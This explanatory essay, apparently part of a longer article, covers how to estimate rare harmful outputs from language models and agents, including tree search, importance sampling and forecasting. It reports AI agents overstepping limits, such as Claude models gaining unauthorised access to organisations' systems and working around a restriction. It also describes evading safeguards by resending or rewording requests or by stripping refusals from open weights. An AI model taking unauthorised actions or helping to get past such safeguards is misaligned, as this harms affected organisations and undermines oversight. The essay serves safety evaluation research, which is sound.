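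A fixed judge makes results repeatable, and a comparison between two models can still be valid despite the judge's errors if they affect both models equally, but often they don't. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses from four models, all derived from the same one. The gap between the success rates the two judges reported varied by up to 24 percentage points across models. They also cite evidence that judges wrongly flag more responses from models with circuit breakers. Large differences between models are safer to rely on. In Zhang's experiment, the most and least safe models kept their ranks under almost every wording, while models in the middle often swapped places.

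The best remedy for false flags is to read the witnesses. A person could read BOA's 31 witnesses for Llama 3.1 8B in perhaps an hour or two. Reading all 1,010 flagged responses in the opening example would take 17 hours at one per minute. For an estimate that combines thousands of weighted responses, the auditor can read 100 flagged ones drawn in proportion to their weights. If 40 are harmful, the corrected estimate is about 40% of the original. *A Coin Flip for Safety* applies a similar correction, but an auditor shouldn't reuse one prompt's percentage for another, because the percentage falls as harm gets rarer.

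Human readers make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 of its hired raters' labels and agreed with 95% of them. If a reader wrongly confirmed 5% of the 1,000 false flags, 50 would remain alongside the 10 real ones. A second reader could reduce the 50 to two or three, provided the two readers' mistakes were independent.

Reading the flagged responses doesn't reveal harm the judge missed. If a judge catches half of all harmful responses, an upper limit of 10^-4 on the rate of harm, based on samples with no flags, becomes 2 × 10^-4, which an auditor could easily accept. But if the judge misses one kind of harm entirely, the samples give no limit for that kind. Reading 300 unflagged responses and finding no harm would show only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged responses are harmful.

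## Can agents and long reasoning be searched in the same way?

An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a file system or an email account. A chatbot's response ends when the model stops writing, but an agent's run can continue after that. The model writes a tool call, a program executes it and returns the result, and the model reads the result before it writes again. A safety audit has to judge the whole run, from the user's request to the agent's last action.

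An agent's response tree alternates between the model's text and replies from the environment, which is everything the tools read or change. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent always lists the files first, then deletes old logs with probability 0.95 or a customer database with probability 0.05. If the listing is the same every time, it adds no branches, and the probability of harm is 0.05.

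Now suppose the listing fails in 10% of runs, and the agent then guesses and deletes the database half the time. The probability of harm rises to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5%. An auditor can calculate the 5% and the 50% from the model's next-token probabilities, but needs another source for the 10%.

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A judge can count harm from such an action as soon as it happens, because the agent can't undo it later. But following a branch means carrying out its actions, so the auditor has to keep the search away from live systems.

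Returning to an earlier branch is also harder than with text, because the program has to restore whatever the tools changed. *ENVS* (2026) describes a search over agents that operate desktop computers. Every branch is a real run on a virtual machine, so the search limits the number of branches per task and per step. It is meant to find successful runs for training, but a safety search on real desktops would also need a real run for every branch.

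Testing agents with fake tools takes fewer resources. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which covers customer-service agents, tools that would change something return made-up replies in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated runs takes under ten minutes. The simulation doesn't test side effects or lasting changes to data, so it could miss harm that depends on how the real system responds.

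### How BOA searches a run

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) adapts BOA to agents. It keeps the relative likelihood threshold from the single-turn version and counts only the model's own tokens towards the probability of a run.

A turn, meaning everything the model writes before the environment replies, can take hundreds of tokens. A search that judged every token would run out of time before the agent made its first tool call. BOA therefore extends a turn in chunks of four tokens, with up to ten alternatives at each step. To score a partial turn, it generates five continuations of 100 tokens and averages the judge's scores.

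BOA searches a separate tree of chunks for each turn. Near the root, it tries many different openings, and further down it favours branches that seem likely to become unsafe. It then takes a sample of the completed turns, executes their tool calls and starts a new tree after each result. Across turns it works breadth-first, so it searches all the second turns in its queue before any third turn.

Searching in chunks makes it easier to miss a rare opening. Single-turn BOA lists every token the decoding rule permits, but the chunked search samples at most ten chunks at a time. With ten permitted tokens at each position, there are 10,000 four-token chunks. An opening token with a probability of 0.01 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in ten samples. Lin and colleagues say that BOA can certify that no unsafe run remains above the threshold, given enough computation. An empty queue doesn't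 establish this if the search never generated most of the chunks.

### What the safety score measures

For each task, BOA reports a safety score:

safety score = probability of safe runs above the threshold / probability of all runs above the threshold

A score of 1 means that every run above the threshold is safe, but it doesn't cover the runs below, which can make up most of what a long-running agent does. Suppose a run has 100 points where the model chooses between two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and all its other tokens are certain. At ε = 10^-4, the default in the single-turn experiments, a run is above the threshold only if it takes the less likely option at most 18 times, which happens in 36% of runs. With 300 such points, only 0.3% of runs are above the threshold. These shares are low because a few very predictable runs pull up the average that sets the threshold.

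BOA also counts a run as safe if its tool call is malformed, because the call never takes effect. But an agent that gets an error message may try again and succeed. The rule also favours agents that make mistakes. If an agent attempts a harmful call in 40% of its runs and gets the syntax wrong in half of those, it scores 0.8. Fixing only the syntax would lower its score to 0.6. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could inflate weaker models' scores, but point out that Llama 3.1 8B, which benefits most from it, still scored lowest. That supports the model's ranking, but its score could still be too high.

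This formulation fixes the environment's replies, so in the disk example BOA would give the agent 0.95 based on the usual listing, although the true probability of a safe run is 0.905.

The paper is also unclear about which quantity its experiments report. The experimental section defines the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge classifies as safe. Suppose BOA finds one refusal, which has a probability of 0.91, and nine unsafe runs, which each have a probability of 0.01. The score is 0.91 by the formula above, but 0.1 as a fraction of runs. Because BOA searches for unsafe branches, a longer search could lower the fraction even if the agent stayed the same. The algorithm is described as weighting each branch by its probability, so the experimental section may just be loosely worded.

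### Results on 72 tasks

Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a standard benchmark, although they describe choosing six tasks from each of eight risk categories, which would give only 48. They selected the tasks using the models' greedy runs. They report that all four models were safe on a third of the tasks, all four were unsafe on a sixth, and the verdicts differed on the rest.

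Qwen2.5 32B had a mean safety score of 0.53, and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.52. Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, these averages don't measure how safe the agents are on the whole benchmark. On the tasks with differing verdicts, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 on the tasks that all four models had handled safely under greedy decoding. If the score is a probability, about 12% of its runs above the threshold on those tasks were unsafe. Harm that common can be found without a tree search. Lin and colleagues compare BOA with a single greedy run and say BOA usually needs 10 to 20 samples. On a task where 12% of runs are unsafe, 15 ordinary runs would include an unsafe one 85% of the time.

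Searches had a 600-second limit and took an average of 358 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and between 122 and 190 seconds for the other models. Testing all four models on 72 tasks would take about 16 hours if the searches ran one after another. The number of tokens generated per task ranged from 1,100 for Llama 3.1 70B to 92,900 for Llama 3.1 8B, which made many invalid tool calls and retried them. Scoring one partial turn can take 500 tokens, so either the 1,100 figure excludes scoring or BOA explored very little of the 70B model's tree.

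Longer jobs would be hard to fit within the time limit. In January 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

Lin and colleagues also used BOA to compare two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. One defence tells the agent not to trust outside instructions, and the other adds general safety rules. These are the mean scores over seven attacks:

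| Model | No defence | Injection-specific | General rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 |

The injection-specific defence raised the score for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain is so large that it must come from at least three of the seven attacks. Lin and colleagues suggest that general rules can be counterproductive for small models, but their evidence is a drop of 0.068, which could come from one attack whose score fell by half.

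### Sampling the reasoning and bounding the answer

People often judge a reasoning model's safety by reading the chain of thought that precedes its answer. Suresh and colleagues used BEAVER to check whether the answers follow the reasoning. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten toxicity prompts and ten secure-code prompts. After each chain, they bounded the probability that the answer, up to 32 tokens, would be harmful. An answer is "risky" if BEAVER proves that this probability is above 10%.

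They counted a toxicity chain as safe if it ended with a decision to refuse, and a secure-code chain as safe if its last draft of the code passed the security check.

| Task and model | Safe chains | Followed by a risky answer | Prompts risky after some chains, safe after others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 103 | 6 (5.8%) | 7 of 10 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 301 | 9 (3.0%) | 0 of 10 |
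| Secure code, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49 | 11 (22%) | 9 of 10 |
| Secure code, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 164 | 80 (49%) | 5 of 10 |

A decision to refuse does make a difference. After toxicity chains that didn't refuse, 58% of R1-Distill's answers and 51% of Qwen3's were risky. But the 3.0% for Qwen3's refusing chains is only a minimum. BEAVER proved one of the 301 answers after those chains safe and left 291 unresolved, so the true share of risky answers could be anywhere from 3.0% to 99.7%. Most of the unresolved answers are probably refusals worded in many different ways.

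In the cases that Suresh and colleagues inspected from the 49% for secure code, the draft had passed the check only because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. The model hadn't switched from safe code to insecure code in these cases, although the 49% can give that impression. Someone who read the chain would still miss the risk.

BEAVER doesn't search the reasoning chains. If one chain in 1,000 leads to a harmful answer, a sample of 50 chains will miss it 95% of the time. Even if BEAVER proved that the answers following all 50 chains were safe, up to 7.1% of chains could still lead to risky answers, by the Clopper-Pearson limit. Since "safe" still allows a harm probability of almost 10%, the prompt's overall harm probability could be as high as 16%.

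Searching every possible reasoning chain is infeasible. Even with the equivalent of 1.2 equally likely options per token, a 1,000-token chain has about 10^79 variants. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can map the full distribution and instead regenerate the rest of a chain many times from selected points. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the model did. An auditor could use the same method to find the points where the outcome is still undecided and concentrate the search there, but the search would still start from chains the model happened to produce.

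### Conversations need a model of the user

Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to reasoning and to conversations, but tested neither because of the computation required. For reasoning models, the weight would cover the chain and the answer together, while the judge could look at the answer alone. For a conversation of n turns, the weight of a sample would be

weight = product over turns 1 to n of p(response) / q(response)

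where p and q are the probabilities of each response under the target and proposal models, given the conversation so far. A simulated user writes the messages in between. These messages don't affect the weight, because the same simulator would write them for either model. But the estimate then describes conversations with the simulator, and if real users rephrase a refused request more often than the simulator does, it may be far too low.

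Real conversations can partly replace the simulator. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the beginnings of past conversations, has a new model write the next response, and measures how often that model misbehaves. The method covers only one new response at a time, in conversations that users had with an earlier model.

*Lumos* (2025) instead has the auditor specify how conversations unfold. In one example, a program samples 1,000 three-turn conversations, drawing each new question at random from those linked to the previous one. If none produced harm, the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm would be about 0.37% per conversation, but only for conversations built from that set of questions. In another example, the program picks the next question based on whether the model complied with the last one.

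Guarantees for single turns weaken quickly when an auditor combines them. If each turn has at least a 90% chance of being safe, whatever came before it, the guaranteed chance that all ten turns of a conversation are safe is only about 35% (0.9^10). *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups similar stages of a conversation and bounds the transitions between them, which roughly doubles the guarantee. In this example, a doubled guarantee of about 70% would still allow harm in up to 30% of conversations.

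### Rare failures in long runs

*SafetyDrift* (2026) reduces each state of an agent's run to a few facts, such as what data the agent has accessed and whether its actions are reversible. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from one state to another, then calculates the probability of eventually reaching a violation. All the agents in its experiments eventually reach one if nobody supervises them. Even a small risk makes a violation likely in a long enough run, since a 0.1% risk per step becomes 63% over 1,000 steps and approaches certainty if the run never ends. The method also can't account for a rare transition absent from the recorded runs.

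Importance sampling can find rarer events, but its weights become unstable in long runs because each token multiplies them by another factor. If each factor typically differs from 1 by 5% in a random direction, the total weight is typically off by a factor of 1.6 after 100 tokens and about 150 after 10,000. Angell and colleagues limit the instability by switching back to the target model after the opening, but that works less well for an agent whose harmful decision comes in its tenth turn.

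Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the proposal model to make the event more likely while penalising it for differing too much from the target model. Unlike Angell's method, theirs needs no examples of the event, but it does need a score that can guide training towards the event. On GPT-2 Small, their method used over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, including training, for events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, it used about 60 times more computation than ordinary sampling.

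Yang and colleagues were motivated by the risk that an agent might delete a database or make an irreversible payment, but they tested outputs of at most 50 tokens and events such as the appearance of a particular word. They chose these because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. Checking a probability estimate of 10^-9 to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 10^11 runs. For an agent that takes a minute per run, that would be 190,000 years of computing.

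Liu and colleagues' method copies promising partial responses and may be better suited to harm that builds up over several steps. It also avoids the long product of token ratios because it uses only the target model. But copying an agent's partial run means copying the state of every file, account and database the agent has changed.

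## Do low-probability harmful responses matter in deployment?

A harm probability applies to one prompt. The damage a deployed model does also depends on how often people send that prompt and how bad the harmful responses are:

expected harm per day = sum over all prompts of (times sent per day × harm probability × severity)

Severity is the average damage from one harmful response, including the cases where the user ignores it and no damage follows.

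ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, a figure TechRound attributes to OpenAI. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists it as the latest official daily count, but the number is probably higher now. OpenAI has since passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time.

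Take two kinds of prompt at that scale. The first is an ordinary question about medicines, which the model answers in a dangerously wrong way with probability 10^-7. The second is a malicious request for dangerous instructions, with a harm probability of 10^-4. The shares of traffic here are invented:

| | Question about medicines | Malicious request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
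| Times sent per day | 25 million | 250 |
| Harm probability | 10^-7 | 10^-4 |
| Harmful responses per day | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Harmful responses per year | About 900 | About 9 |

The medicine question leads to 100 times as many harmful responses, although its harm probability is 1,000 times lower. The malicious request does more damage overall only if its harmful responses are more than 100 times as severe on average. That could easily be true of a request for weapon instructions, since the person asking may intend to use them. It is much less likely for a request for an insulting letter.

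Most of the audits described so far tested requests of the second kind. Angell and colleagues explain that they needed prompts that produce enough misbehaviour to check their estimates by ordinary sampling, and that a typical safe prompt produces too little. They suggest modelling ordinary users' prompts and estimating how often those lead to harm. A rate of 10^-7 would be hard to check, because the judge's false alarms would probably outnumber the harmful responses.

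The harm probability for each kind of prompt should be an average over the ways people word it. If the harm probability is 0.0001 for 99% of the wordings of the malicious request and 0.1 for the other 1%, the average is about 0.0011. The number of harmful responses then rises from 9 a year to about 100, and nearly all of them come from that 1% of wordings.

The same arithmetic helps decide which witnesses matter. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day, or about 912 billion a year. Even if they were all the same prompt, a response with a probability of 10^-14 would appear about once in 110 years. At its loosest setting, BOA can accept responses that improbable, but they matter only if they have a great many variants. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that methods that optimise for a rare behaviour can find examples too rare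 to come up in practice.

### Users who keep trying

The formula treats every prompt as a separate draw, but people who want a harmful response may not stop at the first refusal. With a harm probability of 10^-4, a user who resends the same request needs 10,000 attempts on average, which a simple script could make. If one user a day resent the request until it succeeded, the malicious request in the table would produce about one harmful response a day instead of nine a year.

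A user who never gives up will eventually get a harmful response, and the probability of that response determines how long it takes. At 10^-4, it takes about 10,000 attempts on average, which might take an afternoon. At 10^-9, it takes about a billion, more than almost anyone would make. Reducing the probability from 10^-4 to 10^-9 could therefore be worthwhile even if an ordinary test would probably find no harmful responses in either case.

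But a persistent user can do better by rewording the request. In the paraphrasing experiment, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A user who didn't know which paraphrase was most effective could try each one 20 times, or 500 attempts in total, and would almost certainly succeed. An audit of the original wording is nearly irrelevant against this user, because the auditor needs to know the probability of harm under the most effective wording the user is likely to find.

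I̶n̶ many other cases nobody is trying to find an easier wording.

A hospital that has a model summarise a million patient records sends the same instructions each time, and only the record changes. People who ask about medicines aren't looking for a dangerous answer either. For these users, the right measure of risk is the probability that their own prompt produces a harmful response, regardless of how easily an attacker could reword a malicious request.

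Resending a request also has drawbacks for the user. A program can discard refusals automatically, but some of the remaining responses will be wrong or useless, and a person who needs dangerous instructions often can't tell which. The company may also notice 10,000 nearly identical requests from one account. If it suspends an account after 100 such requests, and each request has a 10^-4 chance of producing a harmful response, the user has only a 1% chance of success per account. Using 100 accounts brings the chance back to 63%.

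### Filters and published weights

A company that runs its own model can also check each response with a filter before the user sees it. If the filter blocks 99% of harmful responses, the harm probability of the malicious request falls from 10^-4 to 10^-6, and users receive about one harmful response every 11 years instead of nine a year. An audit of the model alone would overstate the risk by a factor of 100.

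This calculation assumes that the filter catches rare harmful responses as reliably as common ones. It may not, because rare ones often mix a refusal with compliance, and changes in style can mislead automated judges, which resemble such filters. If the filter caught only half of them, users would still receive four or five a year. An auditor with access to the filter can find out by testing the whole system and counting only the harmful responses that pass the filter.

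Outside filters offer no such protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can run the model without the filters. Suresh and colleagues give this as a reason to verify the model itself, and they focus on open-weight models.

I think this argument needs a qualification,

 though, because a person with the weights can also remove the refusals. Pernice and Aranguri used a version of Qwen 3 4B with its refusal signal removed, and harmful responses that were rare in the original were common in this version. An attacker who has such a version doesn't need to wait for a one-in-10,000 response from the original. A low harm probability in the published model is therefore little defence against a determined attacker.

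Low-probability harmful responses matter more for people who run an open-weight model as published and mean no harm, such as a school that sets up a homework assistant. If the school adds no filter, its pupils get harmful responses at the model's own rate. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so it has a stronger reason to look for rare failures before release than a company that can quickly update its service. Suresh and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could also use verification when deciding whether a version is fit to serve.

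### How severe the rare responses are

Much of the text that judges flag would do little damage. If only 22% of flagged responses are harmful, as human readers found in one study of attacks, the expected harm is almost five times lower than if all of them were. It is lower still if most of that 22% repeats information found in an encyclopedia.

Such discounts are reasonable for an average, but a few responses may account for most of the damage. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful responses do no damage and one does 10,000 units. The average damage is 100 units, yet an auditor who reads ten witnesses has a 90% chance of seeing only responses that do none. Jones and colleagues are most concerned with high-stakes risks, where a single failure could be catastrophic. For these risks, the chance of getting even one harmful response may matter more than the average number.

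Severity also depends on whether anyone can intervene. A person who reads a strange answer about a medicine can check it with a pharmacist, but an agent may act on its mistake immediately. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible. At that rate, a service that handled a billion tool calls a day would carry out eight million irreversible actions. If one in 100,000 of those were a harmful mistake, there would be 80 such mistakes a day, without anyone retrying or rewording prompts to cause them.

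### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can't test every prompt that users will send, but it can measure how likely a harmful response is for a few hundred prompts and try to predict the highest probability among many more. Jones and colleagues do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century.

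Let Q(n) be the harm probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. It serves as a forecast of the highest harm probability among n prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

log(1/Q(n)) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest harm probabilities in the test set, then use the formula to extend the trend to larger n.

For example, suppose the forecast is 10^-6 for 100 prompts and 10^-4 for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

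| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest harm probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The number of prompts here includes only prompts of the kind tested, not all of a service's traffic. A service that gets 250 malicious requests a day would take about 11 years to receive a million of them.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models and their base models. They calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes a single forward pass, instead of sampling responses.

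When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes, the share was 72%. They also compared the method with a simpler one, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test results instead of the ten highest. The table shows the average error as a factor, so 10 means that a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low. The first row covers all the test-set sizes, and the others are for 1,000 test prompts:

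| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set harm probability | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 20 | 320 |

An average error of a factor of 50 is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts outside that range must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test, and the extreme value method underestimated the highest harm probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

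The last row of the table measures the combined risk across many prompts, which the worst prompt alone can't show. If 100,000 prompts each have a harm probability of 10^-5, no single prompt looks dangerous, but sending each of them once gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful response. Jones and colleagues also found high overall risk in their experiments, even when no single prompt was likely to produce harm.

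The fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore drew 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error for the highest harm probability was only a factor of about 1.5. But repeated sampling can't measure probabilities much below one in 500, so the harmful responses in this experiment were much more common than those in the main one.

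Jones and colleagues also tried the method on harmless system prompts that gave Claude a job and a personality, to see whether any would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in a multiple-choice test. These prompts are closer to ordinary use than requests for dangerous instructions. The method's forecast of the highest probability of such a choice was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The researchers warn, however, that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

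Angell and colleagues' forecast for unseen wordings makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. It uses the measured share of test prompts below each harm probability, so it can't predict a harm probability above the highest one in the test. If the highest among their roughly 2,300 test wordings were 40%, the forecast chance of exceeding 40% would be zero, even for a billion new wordings. Jones and colleagues' formula can predict beyond the test set, but it may extend the wrong curve. The two methods could be combined, since importance sampling can supply the harm probabilities that Jones and colleagues replaced with the probability of a fixed sentence.

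Both forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. The experiments couldn't test this assumption, because the researchers split one collection of prompts at random into a test set and a "deployment" set. Pernice and Aranguri add that the trend Jones and colleagues found may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a collection more than how a model's outputs vary. If so, a forecast for one collection may not apply well to another.

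Attackers in particular are likely to break the assumption. In the example above, the worst of 100,000 prompts has a 1.7% probability of producing a harmful response. If someone posts that prompt online and 10,000 people each use it once, they will receive about 170 harmful responses. An accurate forecast for the worst prompt could therefore accompany a forecast of total harm that is far too low. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic, where a company could update the forecast as users' prompts change. They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go well beyond their evidence.

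### What has happened in live systems

An audit calculates probabilities from a model and a decoding rule, but a fault in the serving software can change both. Three such faults affected Claude in August and September 2025, as InfoQ (2025) reported from Anthropic's account. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another, which lasted up to nine days, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a reply to an English prompt could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a compiler error in the top-k calculation, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

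These faults show that a token with a low probability in an audit may not stay rare in use. They aren't evidence that Claude gave more dangerous answers, because users complained about the quality of the responses. If a fault affected one request in 1,000 and raised the probability of harm for those requests from 10^-6 to 10^-2, the average probability across all requests would be 11 times the audited value.

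The faults were also hard to trace because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. On September 12, 18 days after the token-generation fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. A fault that only made harmful responses more common would probably attract fewer complaints than one that produced random foreign characters, and might last longer.

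Recent reports about agents give more direct evidence of harmful actions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing transcripts of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the test set-up had given them internet access.

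Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases. In one category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and in another it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

These incidents support the concern about irreversible actions, but they don't show how likely harm is in ordinary use. Estimating that would require knowing how many comparable runs had no incident, and tests that ask a model to break into computers aren't a sample of what customers do. Some of the actions may also have been quite likely in the situations where they occurred, in which case a few ordinary test runs could have revealed them.

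### From research to safety reports

Angell and colleagues report that some safety evaluations draw hundreds of responses per prompt. Even 300 harmless responses are consistent with a harm probability of about 1%, which is 100 times the probability for the malicious request in the first table.

Developers and governments have taken some interest in better methods. Eight of the ten researchers behind the forecasting study worked at Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute awarded a grant for Angell and colleagues' work, though that doesn't mean the institute uses the method in its own evaluations. Suresh and colleagues propose that model cards, the documents that describe a model at release, include a certified share of risky prompts. Anyone with the weights could recompute this share for the prompts they expect to receive.

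Estimating expected harm from such a figure also requires knowing how often people send each kind of prompt. The companies that run the services can best measure this. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT use by broad topic, which could help weight an audit of common harmless questions. But it excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and its topics are too broad to show how often people make a particular malicious request.
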